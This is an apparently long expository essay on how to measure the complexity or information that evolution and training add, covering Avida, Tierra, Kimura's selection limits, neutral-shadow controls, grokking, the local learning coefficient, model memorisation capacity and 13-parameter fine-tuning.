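This formula treats the sites as independent, so it can miss information that sites hold jointly. Suppose that two sites in an RNA molecule must pair up, A with U and C with G, for the molecule to work. If the four working pairings are equally common, each site has 2 bits of entropy and the formula gives 0 bits of information for each. But only 4 of the 16 combinations work, so the two sites together hold log₂(16/4) = 2 bits.

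We could instead take one working molecule, change each letter in turn and see which changes do no harm. This method has the opposite error. Any single change breaks the pairing, so both sites look completely fixed and the estimate is 4 bits.

The same problem appears on a larger scale if we treat many runs of the toy process as a population:

| Way of estimating physical complexity | Case A: fresh random bits | Case B: same bits every run | Case C: pseudorandom bits |
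|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each site across the runs | 100 bits | 1,000 bits | 100 bits |
| Entropy of whole outputs across the runs | 100 bits | 1,000 bits | 872 bits |
| Changing one bit at a time and checking the score | 100 bits | 100 bits | 100 bits |

In case C, every pseudorandom bit is 0 in about half the runs, so measuring each site separately misses 772 bits. Testing mutants detects only what the objective rewards, so it gives 100 bits in every case, the same as optimisation power.

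Case B also illustrates a problem with real populations. Their members may share a letter at a site because they inherited it from a recent common ancestor, even if any other letter would also work.

### Measuring it in Avida

Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, tracked physical complexity in Avida's self-copying programs. The 3,600 programs occupied a 60 × 60 wraparound grid. Each genome had exactly 100 instructions of 28 possible kinds, and each instruction had a 1% chance of being miscopied. The first program consisted mostly of meaningless code. Programs that evolved to do certain calculations received more processing time.

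*Self-Organisation of Evolving Agent Populations in Digital Ecosystems* (2012) uses alphabet size multiplied by genome length as a workable population size for estimating site entropies. That product is 2,800 here, so 3,600 programs should be enough. Estimating the entropy of whole genomes is much harder because, as Adami and colleagues point out, the correction for a finite sample would be larger than the entropy itself.

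Complexity rose during the run, apart from temporary spikes in the estimate. These spikes occurred when a program with a useful new mutation took over and the rest of its genome spread with it, which biologists call hitchhiking. Sites that didn't matter then looked fixed until new mutations randomised them again. The estimate was also too high at the start, because the population began as copies of a single program.

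For one transition, between generations 2,991 and 3,194, the researchers tested mutants instead. They made every mutant of the dominant program with one change and sampled mutants with up to eight, then extrapolated from the fraction that still worked to estimate how many of all possible genomes would work. The estimated complexity rose from 49.4 to 55.0 instructions' worth of information. They report the gain as 5.7 instructions, or about 27 bits.

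That figure is quite uncertain. Ignoring interactions between sites gives a gain of 6.4 instructions, while allowing for them but leaving out mutants that were better than the original gives 3.0. The reported curve-fitting errors also leave the gain uncertain by almost 3 instructions, if the errors before and after the transition are independent.

Adami and colleagues argue that physical complexity must increase in a fixed environment, because selection removes mutations that corrupt useful information and keeps those that add to it. They restrict this claim to large asexual populations in which an organism's fitness depends only on its own genome. Even then, they seem to overlook that a fitter genome may need less information. Suppose a mutation lets a program copy itself with a loop of 10 instructions instead of 15. The program reproduces faster, so selection favours it, but five sites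 are now free to vary and physical complexity falls.

Complexity did not rise in Tierra, an older system of self-copying programs. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, measured it in a run of 6 billion instructions, during which the longest genomes grew from 80 instructions to 526. One of the original programs, 80 instructions long, had a complexity of about 70, while the nine types of program that first appeared after 2 billion instructions all had complexities between 26 and 44. So selection can continue for a long time, and genomes can get longer, without any gain in complexity. This doesn't contradict Adami and colleagues' claim, because Tierran programs can exploit each other's code, so their fitness depends on their neighbours.

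### Rewarding the steps

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) varied the objective in another Avida experiment. They studied the evolution of EQU, an operation that compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Avida's only logical instruction is NAND, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five NANDs, combined in the right way.

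Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but couldn't perform any logical functions, and evolved for about 16,000 generations. In the standard environment, programs earned extra energy for performing any of nine logical functions. The reward doubled with each additional NAND operation a function required, so the simplest functions doubled a program's energy and EQU multiplied it by 32. Other environments withheld some of these rewards.

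| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row had more chances to find EQU, since they tried an average of 21.5 million genomes each, compared with 12.2 million in the standard environment. But selection did not favour the simpler functions from which EQU could develop. No particular simpler function was essential, but some of them had to give an advantage for EQU to evolve.

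A list of eight extra rewards takes very little information to write down, yet including it raised the number of successes from none to 23. The length of an objective can therefore be a misleading measure of its effect.

In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. They disabled each one in turn and found that EQU depended on 35 of them. The shortest EQU program they could write by hand used 19, so the evolved program relied on 16 more than seem necessary, which is a rough count of its surplus structure. Across all 23 populations that evolved EQU, the median number of instructions it depended on was 28.

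Some of those extra instructions served other purposes. Of the 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions and 3 for reproduction, which the hand-written program couldn't do. Evolution had built EQU from existing parts, many of which the objective had rewarded for other reasons. Whether the extra instructions count as surplus depends on whether we define the objective as EQU alone or the full list of rewards.

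### How fast can selection add information?

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura defined genetic information as minus the logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance.

A simplified version of his argument starts with a gene variant that a fraction p of the population carries. If the variant has no effect on fitness, the probability that it eventually spreads to the whole population is p. If selection guarantees that it spreads, selection has contributed log₂(1/p) bits.

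In 1957, J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many selective deaths it takes for a variant to spread through a population. Selective deaths are deaths, or missing births, that help to change how common the variant is. In a population of N organisms with one copy of each gene, a variant that starts at frequency p requires about N ln(1/p) of them. For p = 1/10,000, selection contributes 13.3 bits and requires 9.2N selective deaths. Whatever the value of p, the ratio is 1/ln 2, or 1.44 bits for every N selective deaths.

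Kimura's formula for the information gained per generation has the same ratio:

H = L/ln 2

The substitutional load, L, is the fitness lost in each generation as better variants replace old ones. Kimura's *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (1960) estimated L at 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. On that basis, Kimura thought the ancestors of today's higher animals had accumulated around 10⁸ bits (12.5 megabytes) since the start of the Cambrian, about 500 million years ago.

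Such figures understate the uncertainty about how much load a population can bear. Haldane assumed that at most about 10% of deaths could be selective. In *Substitution load revisited*, Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025) examined data on 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small plant, in eight environments. Far more than 10% of deaths were selective in every environment, though they caution that the growing conditions weren't natural. They conclude that there is no general formula for the speed limit, because it depends on whether selection acts before or after crowding reduces the population.

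A more fundamental problem is that Kimura's calculation treats selection as certain to succeed. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, allow for chance. If the same population evolved many times with selection and many times without it, each set of runs would give a distribution of outcomes. They define information as the KL divergence of the distribution with selection from the one without, so their baseline is neutral evolution. This definition applies to the frequencies of all the genotypes in the population, to the genotype of one randomly chosen member, or to a trait such as height. The information never increases as we go down that list, so the amount in a trait is a lower bound on the amount in the genotype.

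In each generation, selection changes the probability of choosing a parent with genotype g from x, its frequency, to xw, where w is its fitness relative to the population's average. The KL divergence between these two distributions is

C = Σ xw log₂ w

Each choice of a parent can add at most C bits to the population-level information. The limit is therefore NC bits per generation for asexual organisms, or 2NC if selection acts on both parents.

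For example, suppose that half of an asexual population has fitness 10% above average and the other half 10% below. Then C is 0.0072 bits, so in a population of 10,000 the limit is 72 bits per generation. If we take the load to be the gap between the fitter half and the average, Kimura's formula gives only about 0.14 bits.

Selection approaches the higher limit only when it is weak. Much of the effect of strong selection is to make a variant spread faster, which doesn't change the final outcome. In the extreme case, where only carriers of a variant reproduce, the variant takes over in one generation and selection gains only 1 bit per unit of C. Very weak selection can gain up to N bits.

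Hledík and colleagues calculate that a species with an effective population of 10,000 could in theory accumulate 600 million bits in a million generations, which is a tenth of the capacity of the human genome. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some selection would have reversed earlier changes.

One of their simulations shows how much the neutral baseline matters. It followed 40 organisms with 1,000 genes, with two variants of each gene, one slightly better than the other. Selection accumulated 88 bits, less than a tenth of a bit per gene. But in such a small population, one variant usually takes over by chance, so at any moment most genes are the same in every organism. Even without selection, a standard approximation puts the average entropy at only 0.09 bits per gene, so the physical complexity estimated from site entropies would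 already be about 900 bits.

### Integrated information in animats

Another approach is to measure the evolved machinery rather than the genome. In *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) evolved controllers for simulated animals, or animats, that had to get through a maze. Each controller had twelve binary nodes: six sensors, two motors and four internal nodes. A signal in each doorway indicated the direction of the next door but disappeared as soon as the animat moved on, so the animat needed memory to use it.

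The study compared six measures in 64 experiments, each with 300 genomes over 50,000 generations. One measure was integrated information, which is how much more a network's present state reveals about its previous state when the network is considered as a whole than when its parts are considered separately. Suppose two binary nodes each copy their own value at every step. Each node's present value reveals its previous one, so the integrated information is zero. If the nodes swap values instead, neither reveals its own previous value, but together they reveal both. The integrated information is then 2 bits if all states are equally likely.

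For larger networks, we have to find the division into parts that loses the least information, after adjusting for the sizes of the parts. Edlund and colleagues then looked for the group of nodes with the highest value. This search is practical for 12 nodes, but the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* can be divided in about 4.8 × 10⁴⁵⁷ ways.

They compared the runs near the end of evolution, using rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the runs in exactly the same order:

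| Measure | Rank correlation with fitness |
|---|---|
| Integrated information | 0.94 |
| Predictive information (from sensors to motors one step later) | 0.63 |
| Total information passed from one step to the next | 0.34 |

These correlations suggest that navigating this maze well requires a controller to combine information from several sources, but they don't show that integrated information causes success. The runs fell into two fairly distinct groups, because fitness above 70% of the maximum required at least one bit of memory. Much of the correlation could therefore reflect the difference between controllers with and without memory.

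Edlund and colleagues used fitness as an "independent arbiter" of the measures, reasoning that complexity should increase as an animat adapts. This is a reasonable way to find out which kinds of processing a task needs, but it can't validate a measure of surplus. Two controllers that perform equally well might have very different amounts of unnecessary structure, and a measure that detected the difference would correlate less well with fitness. In the toy process, all three cases have the same fitness, so this test couldn't support any measure that distinguishes them.

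The best-performing animat had some surplus of this kind. Three of its four internal nodes were still connected to the network but no longer affected the animat's fitness. Edlund and colleagues suggest that these nodes may have been useful earlier.

### Complexity without selection

Complexity can also rise by chance. Stephen Jay Gould compared evolution to a drunkard's walk beside a wall. Suppose an organism starts with one part and is equally likely to gain or lose a part at each step, except that it can't lose its last one. After 100 steps, such organisms will have about 8.5 parts on average, although nothing favours having more.

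In their 2010 book *Biology's First Law*, the biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon argue that complexity tends to increase even when nothing sets a minimum level of complexity, unless selection or some constraint prevents this. By complexity they mean how many kinds of parts an organism has, or how different its parts are, whether or not the differences are useful.

They reason that parts which start out the same will accumulate different random changes. If two identical leg segments each change in length at random by 0.1 mm per generation, the typical difference between them will be about 1.4 mm after 100 generations, and it will keep growing. This is hard to dispute for independent random changes, but it concerns a very modest kind of complexity, since a pile of pebbles also becomes more varied as the pebbles chip in different places.

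Lynch argues that mutations that insert extra DNA, such as the introns that interrupt many genes, are often slightly harmful, and that selection removes them efficiently only in large populations. For example, an insertion might lower fitness by one part in a million in an organism with one copy of each gene. In a population of 10,000, a standard formula gives it about 99% of a harmless insertion's chance of spreading to every member. In a population of 10 million, the fraction is about one 24-millionth.

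Large organisms tend to have small populations, so Lynch attributes much of the structure of their genomes to genetic drift, the random changes in gene frequencies that occur in any finite population. Some of this structure may later acquire a use through selection. On this view, selection often directly keeps genomes simple, and complexity appears where selection is too weak to prevent it.

Kimura later argued in *The neutral theory of molecular evolution* (1991) that most changes in DNA and proteins spread through random drift and make no difference to fitness. If so, the number of differences between a species and its ancestors is a poor measure of how much information selection has added.

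### Subtracting a neutral control

To find out what selection contributed, we can compare an evolving population with a neutral control, in which random choice replaces selection. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed the best-known version for artificial life, as part of a method called evolutionary activity statistics. It works as follows:

1. Choose the components to follow, such as genes, whole genotypes or species.
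2. Give each component a counter, and add 1 to it at every time step in which the component is present. In some versions, the counter rises by the number of copies.
3. Add up the counters of all the components that are still present, then divide by the number of components to get the mean activity.
4. Run a "neutral shadow" alongside the real population. Whenever an organism reproduces in the real population, a randomly chosen one reproduces in the shadow. Whenever one dies, a randomly chosen one dies in the shadow. Mutations occur at the same rate in both.
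5. Calculate the same statistics for the shadow and subtract them. The shadow also shows how long components tend to last by luck. A component that lasts much longer than that counts as a probable adaptation.

Suppose that three genes in the real population have been present for 400, 30 and 20 steps, and three in the shadow for 60, 40 and 20. The mean activity is 150 in the real population and 40 in the shadow, so the excess is 110. Almost all of it comes from the first gene, which has lasted far longer than any in the shadow.

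Activity measures how long components last, not how much structure they have, so a single useful letter and an elaborate set of instructions get the same score if they survive equally long. However, we could use the same shadow with physical or statistical complexity to subtract the complexity that arises without selection.

The difference would still be hard to interpret, partly because of hitchhiking. A useless gene can survive for a long time in the real population if it is in a successful genome, but in the shadow no genome is successful for long except by luck. Subtracting the shadow would therefore count the useless gene as an adaptation.

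Selection and chance can also together produce what neither would produce alone. In the population that Lenski and colleagues followed most closely, a mutation destroyed a program's ability to perform NAND and roughly halved its fitness. The next mutation in that lineage produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. The lineage needed luck to survive the first mutation and selection to spread the second. A shadow without selection would almost certainly not have accumulated the other instructions that EQU requires, so the subtraction would attribute EQU entirely to selection.

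The neutral shadow is most misleading where selection only preserves what already exists. After subfunctionalisation, for example, an organism needs both copies of a duplicated gene, so selection removes any mutant that loses either, although it never favoured having two genes over one. In the shadow, nothing prevents both copies from decaying, so the two-gene arrangement wouldn't last. From this comparison we would therefore attribute the arrangement to selection, even though it arose by chance and selection only preserved it.

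A second control could separate these roles. In a system like Avida, we could let harmful mutations reduce fitness as usual but give beneficial mutations no advantage. Complexity that appeared in this control but not in the neutral shadow would depend on selection to preserve existing functions, but not on selection for better ones. Comparing the control with the full run would show how much difference adaptation made. Some ambiguity would remain, because adaptation also changes which functions selection can preserve.

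We can't do this for the history of life, because there is only one run and no shadow to compare it with. Experiments on smaller parts of living systems are more feasible. Hledík and colleagues point out that biologists have measured how strongly random DNA sequences switch on a gene in yeast and bacteria, which gives an approximate neutral distribution for that trait. If a healthy cell needs a level of gene activity that only one random sequence in 1,000 would produce, selection has to supply about 10 bits. But this again measures the difficulty of the target, and doesn't show how much structure the cell uses to reach it.

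## What has been measured in trained neural networks?

Researchers can inspect every weight of a neural network and repeat its training as often as they like, so they can sometimes work out exactly what structure the training produced. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for a small transformer that learned to add whole numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap around as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7.

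The network had about 227,000 weights. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and its loss depended only on how much probability it gave to the right answers. Training also used weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the other sums right. Researchers call this delayed shift from memorising to generalising "grokking".

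### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to add by rotating points around circles. The algorithm works like this:

1. Choose a frequency k and let w = 2πk/113. Represent the inputs a and b by the cosines and sines of wa and wb.
2. Combine these with identities from trigonometry, such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, calculate cos(w(a+b−c)). This equals 1 when c is right and is smaller for every other c.
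4. Repeat for several frequencies and add up the results.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.998. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 2.6.

The evidence for this account is strong. The formula in step 4 explains 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

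Nothing in the loss refers to circles or frequencies, and all frequencies are equivalent in the task. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant modulo 113 preserves addition, and a suitable constant turns any frequency into any other. Which frequencies a network uses must therefore depend on its random starting weights and the random choice of training sums. There are 3.8 million ways to choose 5 of the 56 available frequencies, so specifying the choice takes about 22 bits. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the way these features emerge in two-layer networks to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, a term for parts of a network that happen to start with favourable weights.

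Later work suggests that the 2023 account is less general than it seemed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that Fourier transforms, the mathematics behind these frequencies, are specific to modular addition. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), other researchers found that different training settings can lead to different mechanisms. One-layer transformers use a few frequencies, but simpler networks without attention use all of them, which would be 56 in this case.

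Reverse engineering can therefore identify structure that the objective didn't specify, and the variety of mechanisms shows that this structure wasn't required. But any network that gets unseen sums right needs some method of adding, and Nanda and colleagues didn't try to measure how much more complex this method was than necessary.

### How precisely must we specify the weights?

We can use the local learning coefficient to measure a network's complexity in bits without understanding its mechanism. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) estimate how many settings near a trained network's weights have almost the same loss. If many do, we can specify the weights less precisely, which takes fewer bits.

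Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. (In some cases there is also a factor that depends on log ε.) Locating this region within the neighbourhood takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits, and each time we halve ε it takes another λ bits.

In the simplest case, which statisticians call regular, the loss is shaped like a bowl in every direction. With d weights, it rises above its minimum by

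a₁x₁² + a₂x₂² + … + a_d x_d²

where each x is the distance of one weight from its best value and every a is positive. The region where this is less than ε is an ellipsoid with half-widths √(ε/a₁), √(ε/a₂) and so on. Its volume is proportional to the product of the half-widths, which is proportional to ε^(d/2). So λ = d/2, or half the number of weights. With 1,000 weights, halving ε takes 500 more bits.

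Neural networks aren't regular, because we can usually change their weights in many ways without affecting what they do. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two losses that each depend on two weights. The table gives the number of bits needed to locate the low-loss region for each, when both weights lie between −1 and 1.

| Loss | λ | Bits for ε = 10⁻⁴ | Bits for ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 13.6 | 26.9 |
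| x²y⁴ | 1/4 | 2.4 | 5.7 |

The second loss is zero along two whole lines, so much less precision is necessary.

These bits are a local form of optimisation power. The baseline is a random setting of the weights near the trained one, and settings are ranked by their loss. The toy process would therefore score 100 bits in all three cases. However, two networks with the same loss can have different values of λ, because the calculation covers only the settings near each network's trained weights.

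### Estimating the coefficient

We can't measure the volume directly when there are millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead start at the trained weights and take many small random steps. Each step favours lower loss and includes a pull back towards the starting point. If n is the number of training examples, the estimate is

λ ≈ (n/ln n) × (average loss along the way − loss at the start)

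With 50,000 examples and an average rise of 0.02, this gives 92.

The formula works because the sampling weights a rise of ε in the loss by e^(−nε/ln n). If the volume grows as ε^λ, the density of volume at that rise is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The average rise is then exactly λ ln n/n, and multiplying it by n/ln n gives λ.

Theorists know the true coefficient for deep linear networks, in which every layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. The estimates were accurate for such networks with up to 100 million weights. For most other networks, nobody knows the true value.

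The estimate can also be negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient, if the sampling reaches a lower loss than the starting point. An untrained network is rarely at a minimum, so the method is unsuitable for it, and we can't check that the score is zero before optimisation. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that the sampler's settings had to be tuned to keep the calculation numerically stable, and that its learning rate was six times higher in one experiment than in another.

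Comparisons between similar networks are safer. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. The training loss fell to zero in most runs, but the estimated coefficient still varied. If two runs have the same training loss, the difference between their coefficients wasn't needed to reach that loss. This is the closest the method comes to isolating surplus complexity. But runs with higher coefficients were less accurate on new images, so the surplus may be memorised detail rather than useful structure.

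*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects the coefficient λ with file compression. It proves that a sender can transmit n data points by describing a model and then the data, using about λ log n bits more than a sender who already knew the true source. For a billion data points, each unit of λ adds about 30 bits. The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that the model can represent their source exactly, but neither assumption holds for language models.

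They then tested the connection on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many stages of training. Models with higher estimated coefficients tended to be harder to compress. When the models were compressed by storing their weights with fewer digits, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training. This is evidence that the estimates are meaningful at that scale, but both the coefficient and compressibility describe the whole solution, including everything the objective required.

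### Networks that become simpler as they learn

Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 3,831 sums modulo 113. Each sum has 113 possible answers, so memorising them all takes about 26,000 bits. A program for addition modulo 113 is far shorter. We might therefore expect a network's description to get longer as it memorises and shorter when it finds the rule.

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* tested this on transformers that learned to add, subtract, multiply or divide modulo 113. At each stage of training, the researchers estimated the network's description length as follows:

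1. Replace the weights in each layer with a simpler approximation, built from fewer independent patterns.
2. Round the resulting numbers to a coarse grid.
3. Reject the result if it changes the training loss by more than a tolerance ε.
4. Compress what is left with an ordinary file-compression program.
5. Search for the amounts of simplification and rounding that give the smallest file.

One method compressed neural networks 30 to 40 times better than simpler methods. With regularisation (weight decay and other pressures towards simplicity), the networks' description length rose during memorisation and fell as they generalised. Without regularisation, it stayed high and the networks never generalised.

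The pattern is easy to miss with a weaker method. Compressing the original weights gave an almost flat line. Rounding without step 1 gave files about twice as large, and the rise and fall no longer appeared in networks that learned addition or subtraction with weight decay.

The method also depends on the choice of the tolerance, ε. The main experiments set it to 1, which is loose. If a network gives every right answer a probability close to 100%, its simplified version can give each one 37% and still pass. But the rise and fall also appeared at other tolerances.

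In theory, a short description guarantees good performance on new examples. With around 2,550 training examples, as in the addition task, the guarantee is informative only if the network can be described in less than about a kilobyte. None of the networks was small enough, so all the guarantees were vacuous. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) also found that several indicators of complexity fall together during grokking. It describes its explanation as a hypothesis about transformers, not a proof about how gradient descent behaves.

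These experiments show why we can't measure added structure by subtracting a network's earlier complexity from its later complexity: a loss of memorised detail can hide a gain in structure. From memorisation to generalisation, the result would be negative, even though the network now has a working method of arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues found that their network developed its Fourier algorithm gradually, before its performance on new sums suddenly improved as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

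The regularisation in the main experiments penalised the number of independent patterns each layer used, which is closely related to what step 1 measures. Simplicity was therefore part of the objective for those networks, so their fall in complexity doesn't count as surplus simplicity either.

### How much can a network memorise?

Memorisation is easier to measure because we can train a network on random sequences, which have no patterns that could help with new examples. Any improvement in predicting particular training sequences must then come from memorising them. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) used this method and found that as the amount of data increased, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models in the GPT family.

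Ordinary text contains patterns, so Morris and colleagues divide the information a model stores about it into two parts. Generalisation is information about the process that produces such text. "Unintended memorisation" is information about the particular training set that couldn't be worked out from the process alone. For example, a model that uses grammar to predict the next word of a sentence is generalising, but one that predicts a stranger's phone number has probably memorised it.

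The figure of 3.6 bits isn't universal:

| What the network stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Random sequences, in GPT-style models | 3.6 |
| Synthetic facts, in transformers | 2 |
| Random sequences, in a small adapter for a 1.5-billion-parameter model | At least 2.0 |
| Random labels, in small transformers | 0.78 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports the estimate for synthetic facts, which comes from earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li. The estimate for random labels comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which trained transformers of six widths and fitted a straight line to the largest amount each could store. Forcing the line through zero raised the estimate to 0.83.

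*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) shows how a memorisation score can miss learning. It measured adapters, small sets of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the original model unchanged. The score counted a random sequence as partly memorised only if the model could encode it in fewer than 704 bits. In one 0.5-billion-parameter model, training reduced the average encoding length of unseen random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840, so the adapter had learned what random sequences generally look like. But with the largest dataset, no training sequence fell below 704 bits, so the score was zero.

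Morris and colleagues say that models memorise until their capacity is full, and that "grokking" then begins. That doesn't seem to explain grokking in the modular-addition network. Even at 0.78 bits per parameter, the network could store about 177,000 bits, almost seven times as much as its training answers contained. Unless weight decay greatly reduced its capacity, it generalised long before that capacity could have been full.

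Capacity also doesn't measure surplus. When the data are random, memorising every bit lowers the training loss, so the objective required all of that memorisation. "Unintended" memorisation of ordinary text also lowers the loss, even if the people who trained the model didn't want it.

### Thirteen parameters

We can use fine-tuning to study how much information an existing model needs to learn a new skill. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a language model's mathematical ability while training as few parameters as possible.

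TinyLoRA is an extreme version of the usual adapter. For each of the model's weight matrices, it creates a few fixed random patterns from the matrix's strongest components and adds a mixture of them to the matrix. Training adjusts only the proportions of the mixture. Many matrices can share the same proportions, so there can be as few as one trained parameter.

With 13 trained parameters, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. At 16 bits each, the 13 parameters take up 208 bits (26 bytes). Training involved about 90,000 graded answers (7,500 problems, three passes and four answers per problem). Each answer was graded right or wrong, so the rewards contained at most 90,000 bits of information, and 208 bits were enough to store most of the useful part.

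How impressive this is depends on how good the model was to begin with. In the text, Morris and colleagues put its untrained score at 76%, which would make the gain 15 percentage points. But their table of results on harder problems, which takes its untrained scores from earlier work, gives 88.2% for the same model:

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | Average over six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 40.3% |
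| 13 | 91.8% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 55.2% |

The two baselines probably come from different test set-ups. If so, presentation alone can change the untrained model's score by 12 points, and part of the 15-point gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format.

The average over six tests is more convincing, because training 13 parameters achieved about two-thirds of the gain from training the whole model. But nearly two-thirds of the 13-parameter gain came from two competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which together have only 70 problems.

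Supervised fine-tuning was much less effective with so few parameters. It scored 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters, up from 76% but below 88.2%. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation makes a model learn every detail of the example answers, most of which are irrelevant to correctness. Two correct answers that differ only in such details get the same reward. This fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to change a model less than imitation does.

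Small updates were also enough in other experiments. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used 100 problems to train adapters to imitate models that had already undergone reinforcement learning. The adapters matched those models on two mathematics tests, across four pairs of models, with between 0.27% and 0.49% as many parameters as the base model. The 13-parameter result is far stronger evidence, because 0.27% of a 7-billion-parameter model is still 19 million parameters.

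In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) extended the approach beyond mathematics to programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model with an ordinary adapter. They then trained a TinyLoRA version to imitate it and rounded each trained parameter to one of five values. The final models kept 84% to 97% of the first model's accuracy, and their updates were 14,796 times more compressible on average.

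Because the updates were so small, Zhu and colleagues could prove that the models would do well on new problems of the same kind. The penalty in their guarantee is roughly

√(C ln 2 / 2m)

where C is the size of the update in bits and m is the number of training problems. In three of the subjects, there were between 439,000 and 505,000 problems and the penalty was 7 or 8 percentage points. Working backwards, each update must have taken up roughly 6,000 to 9,000 bits, or about a kilobyte. The guaranteed accuracy was between 9 and 51 points higher than the untrained model's.

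### New structure or a switch?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that training gave the model new capabilities. Their guarantee shows that the model hadn't only memorised the training problems. But it doesn't show that the untrained model lacked these capabilities, because a model able to solve a problem could still fail by putting its answer in the wrong format. For example, general-knowledge answers counted only if they were inside a box, and database queries only if they were between particular tags.

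Morris and colleagues suggest instead that the model may already have had the necessary knowledge, and that training changed only its style, perhaps by making its answers longer. Some of their other results support this. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance, as we would expect if they already had more of the skill. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, whose original training may have included similar problems.

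The reward also seems to have required little change. If the untrained model solved every problem with probability 76%, raising this to 91% would require a KL divergence of 0.11 bits per problem. Raising it from 88.2% to 91.8% would require 0.01 bits. Making the model reliably solve a problem that it had got right once in a million attempts would require 20 bits.

Anyone who has the original model and the 26 bytes can rebuild the trained model almost immediately, using a short program that generates the random patterns. Training therefore added at most 208 bits to the model's description, apart from that program. This limit covers both what the objective required and any surplus. It also applies to observers with ordinary computers, because rebuilding the model takes very little computation, unlike rebuilding AlphaZero's weights from their short description.

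However, a small update can have large effects. In case C of the toy process, a new 128-bit seed changes about half of the 900 pseudorandom values. If a model already contained a thousand different programs, 10 bits would be enough to choose which one to run. A small update could produce only a limited number of different models, but those models could behave very differently from each other. A few bits can also produce intricate patterns when a system applies them repeatedly, as in cellular automata. A model that writes thousands of words of reasoning might do something similar, so a 26-byte update doesn't rule out new structure in its behaviour.

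We could test whether training brought out an existing ability by sampling many answers from the original model and checking how often it already used the same methods. We could also train the model with random rewards as a control. If it improved almost as much, the improvement couldn't have come from learning which answers were right.

Small updates may be more useful for estimating what the objective required. The size of the smallest update found that reaches a given score is an upper limit on the bits needed to reach it from that starting model. We could compare this limit with the compressed size of an ordinary update that reaches the same score. Zhu and colleagues come close to this comparison, finding that most of the information in their first models' updates was unnecessary for most of the accuracy. But the unnecessary information would include random detail as well as structure,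 and their experiments don't separate the two.

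## Can any of these measures be independent of the observer's model?

The 26-byte update that improved a language model's mathematics describes the trained model only to someone who already has the original. Anyone else would also need the original's 7.6 billion parameters. Both counts are correct, but they assume different starting points. Every measure of added complexity depends on choices such as what we assume the observer already has, and we can see how much each choice matters by changing it and keeping the others fixed.

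### A fact about the world or about our beliefs?

Optimisation power needs a baseline probability distribution, and many people think of probabilities as beliefs. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected that if the baseline represents our beliefs, learning how an agent works would make its results "objectively less optimized", because they would surprise us less. An optimisation algorithm would even no longer count as one for the programmer who wrote it and knows where it will end up.

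Altair replied that this misreads the measure, which is how surprised you would be by the result if you believed that no optimiser was present. Learning about the optimiser makes the result less surprising, but it doesn't change how surprising the result would be under that belief.

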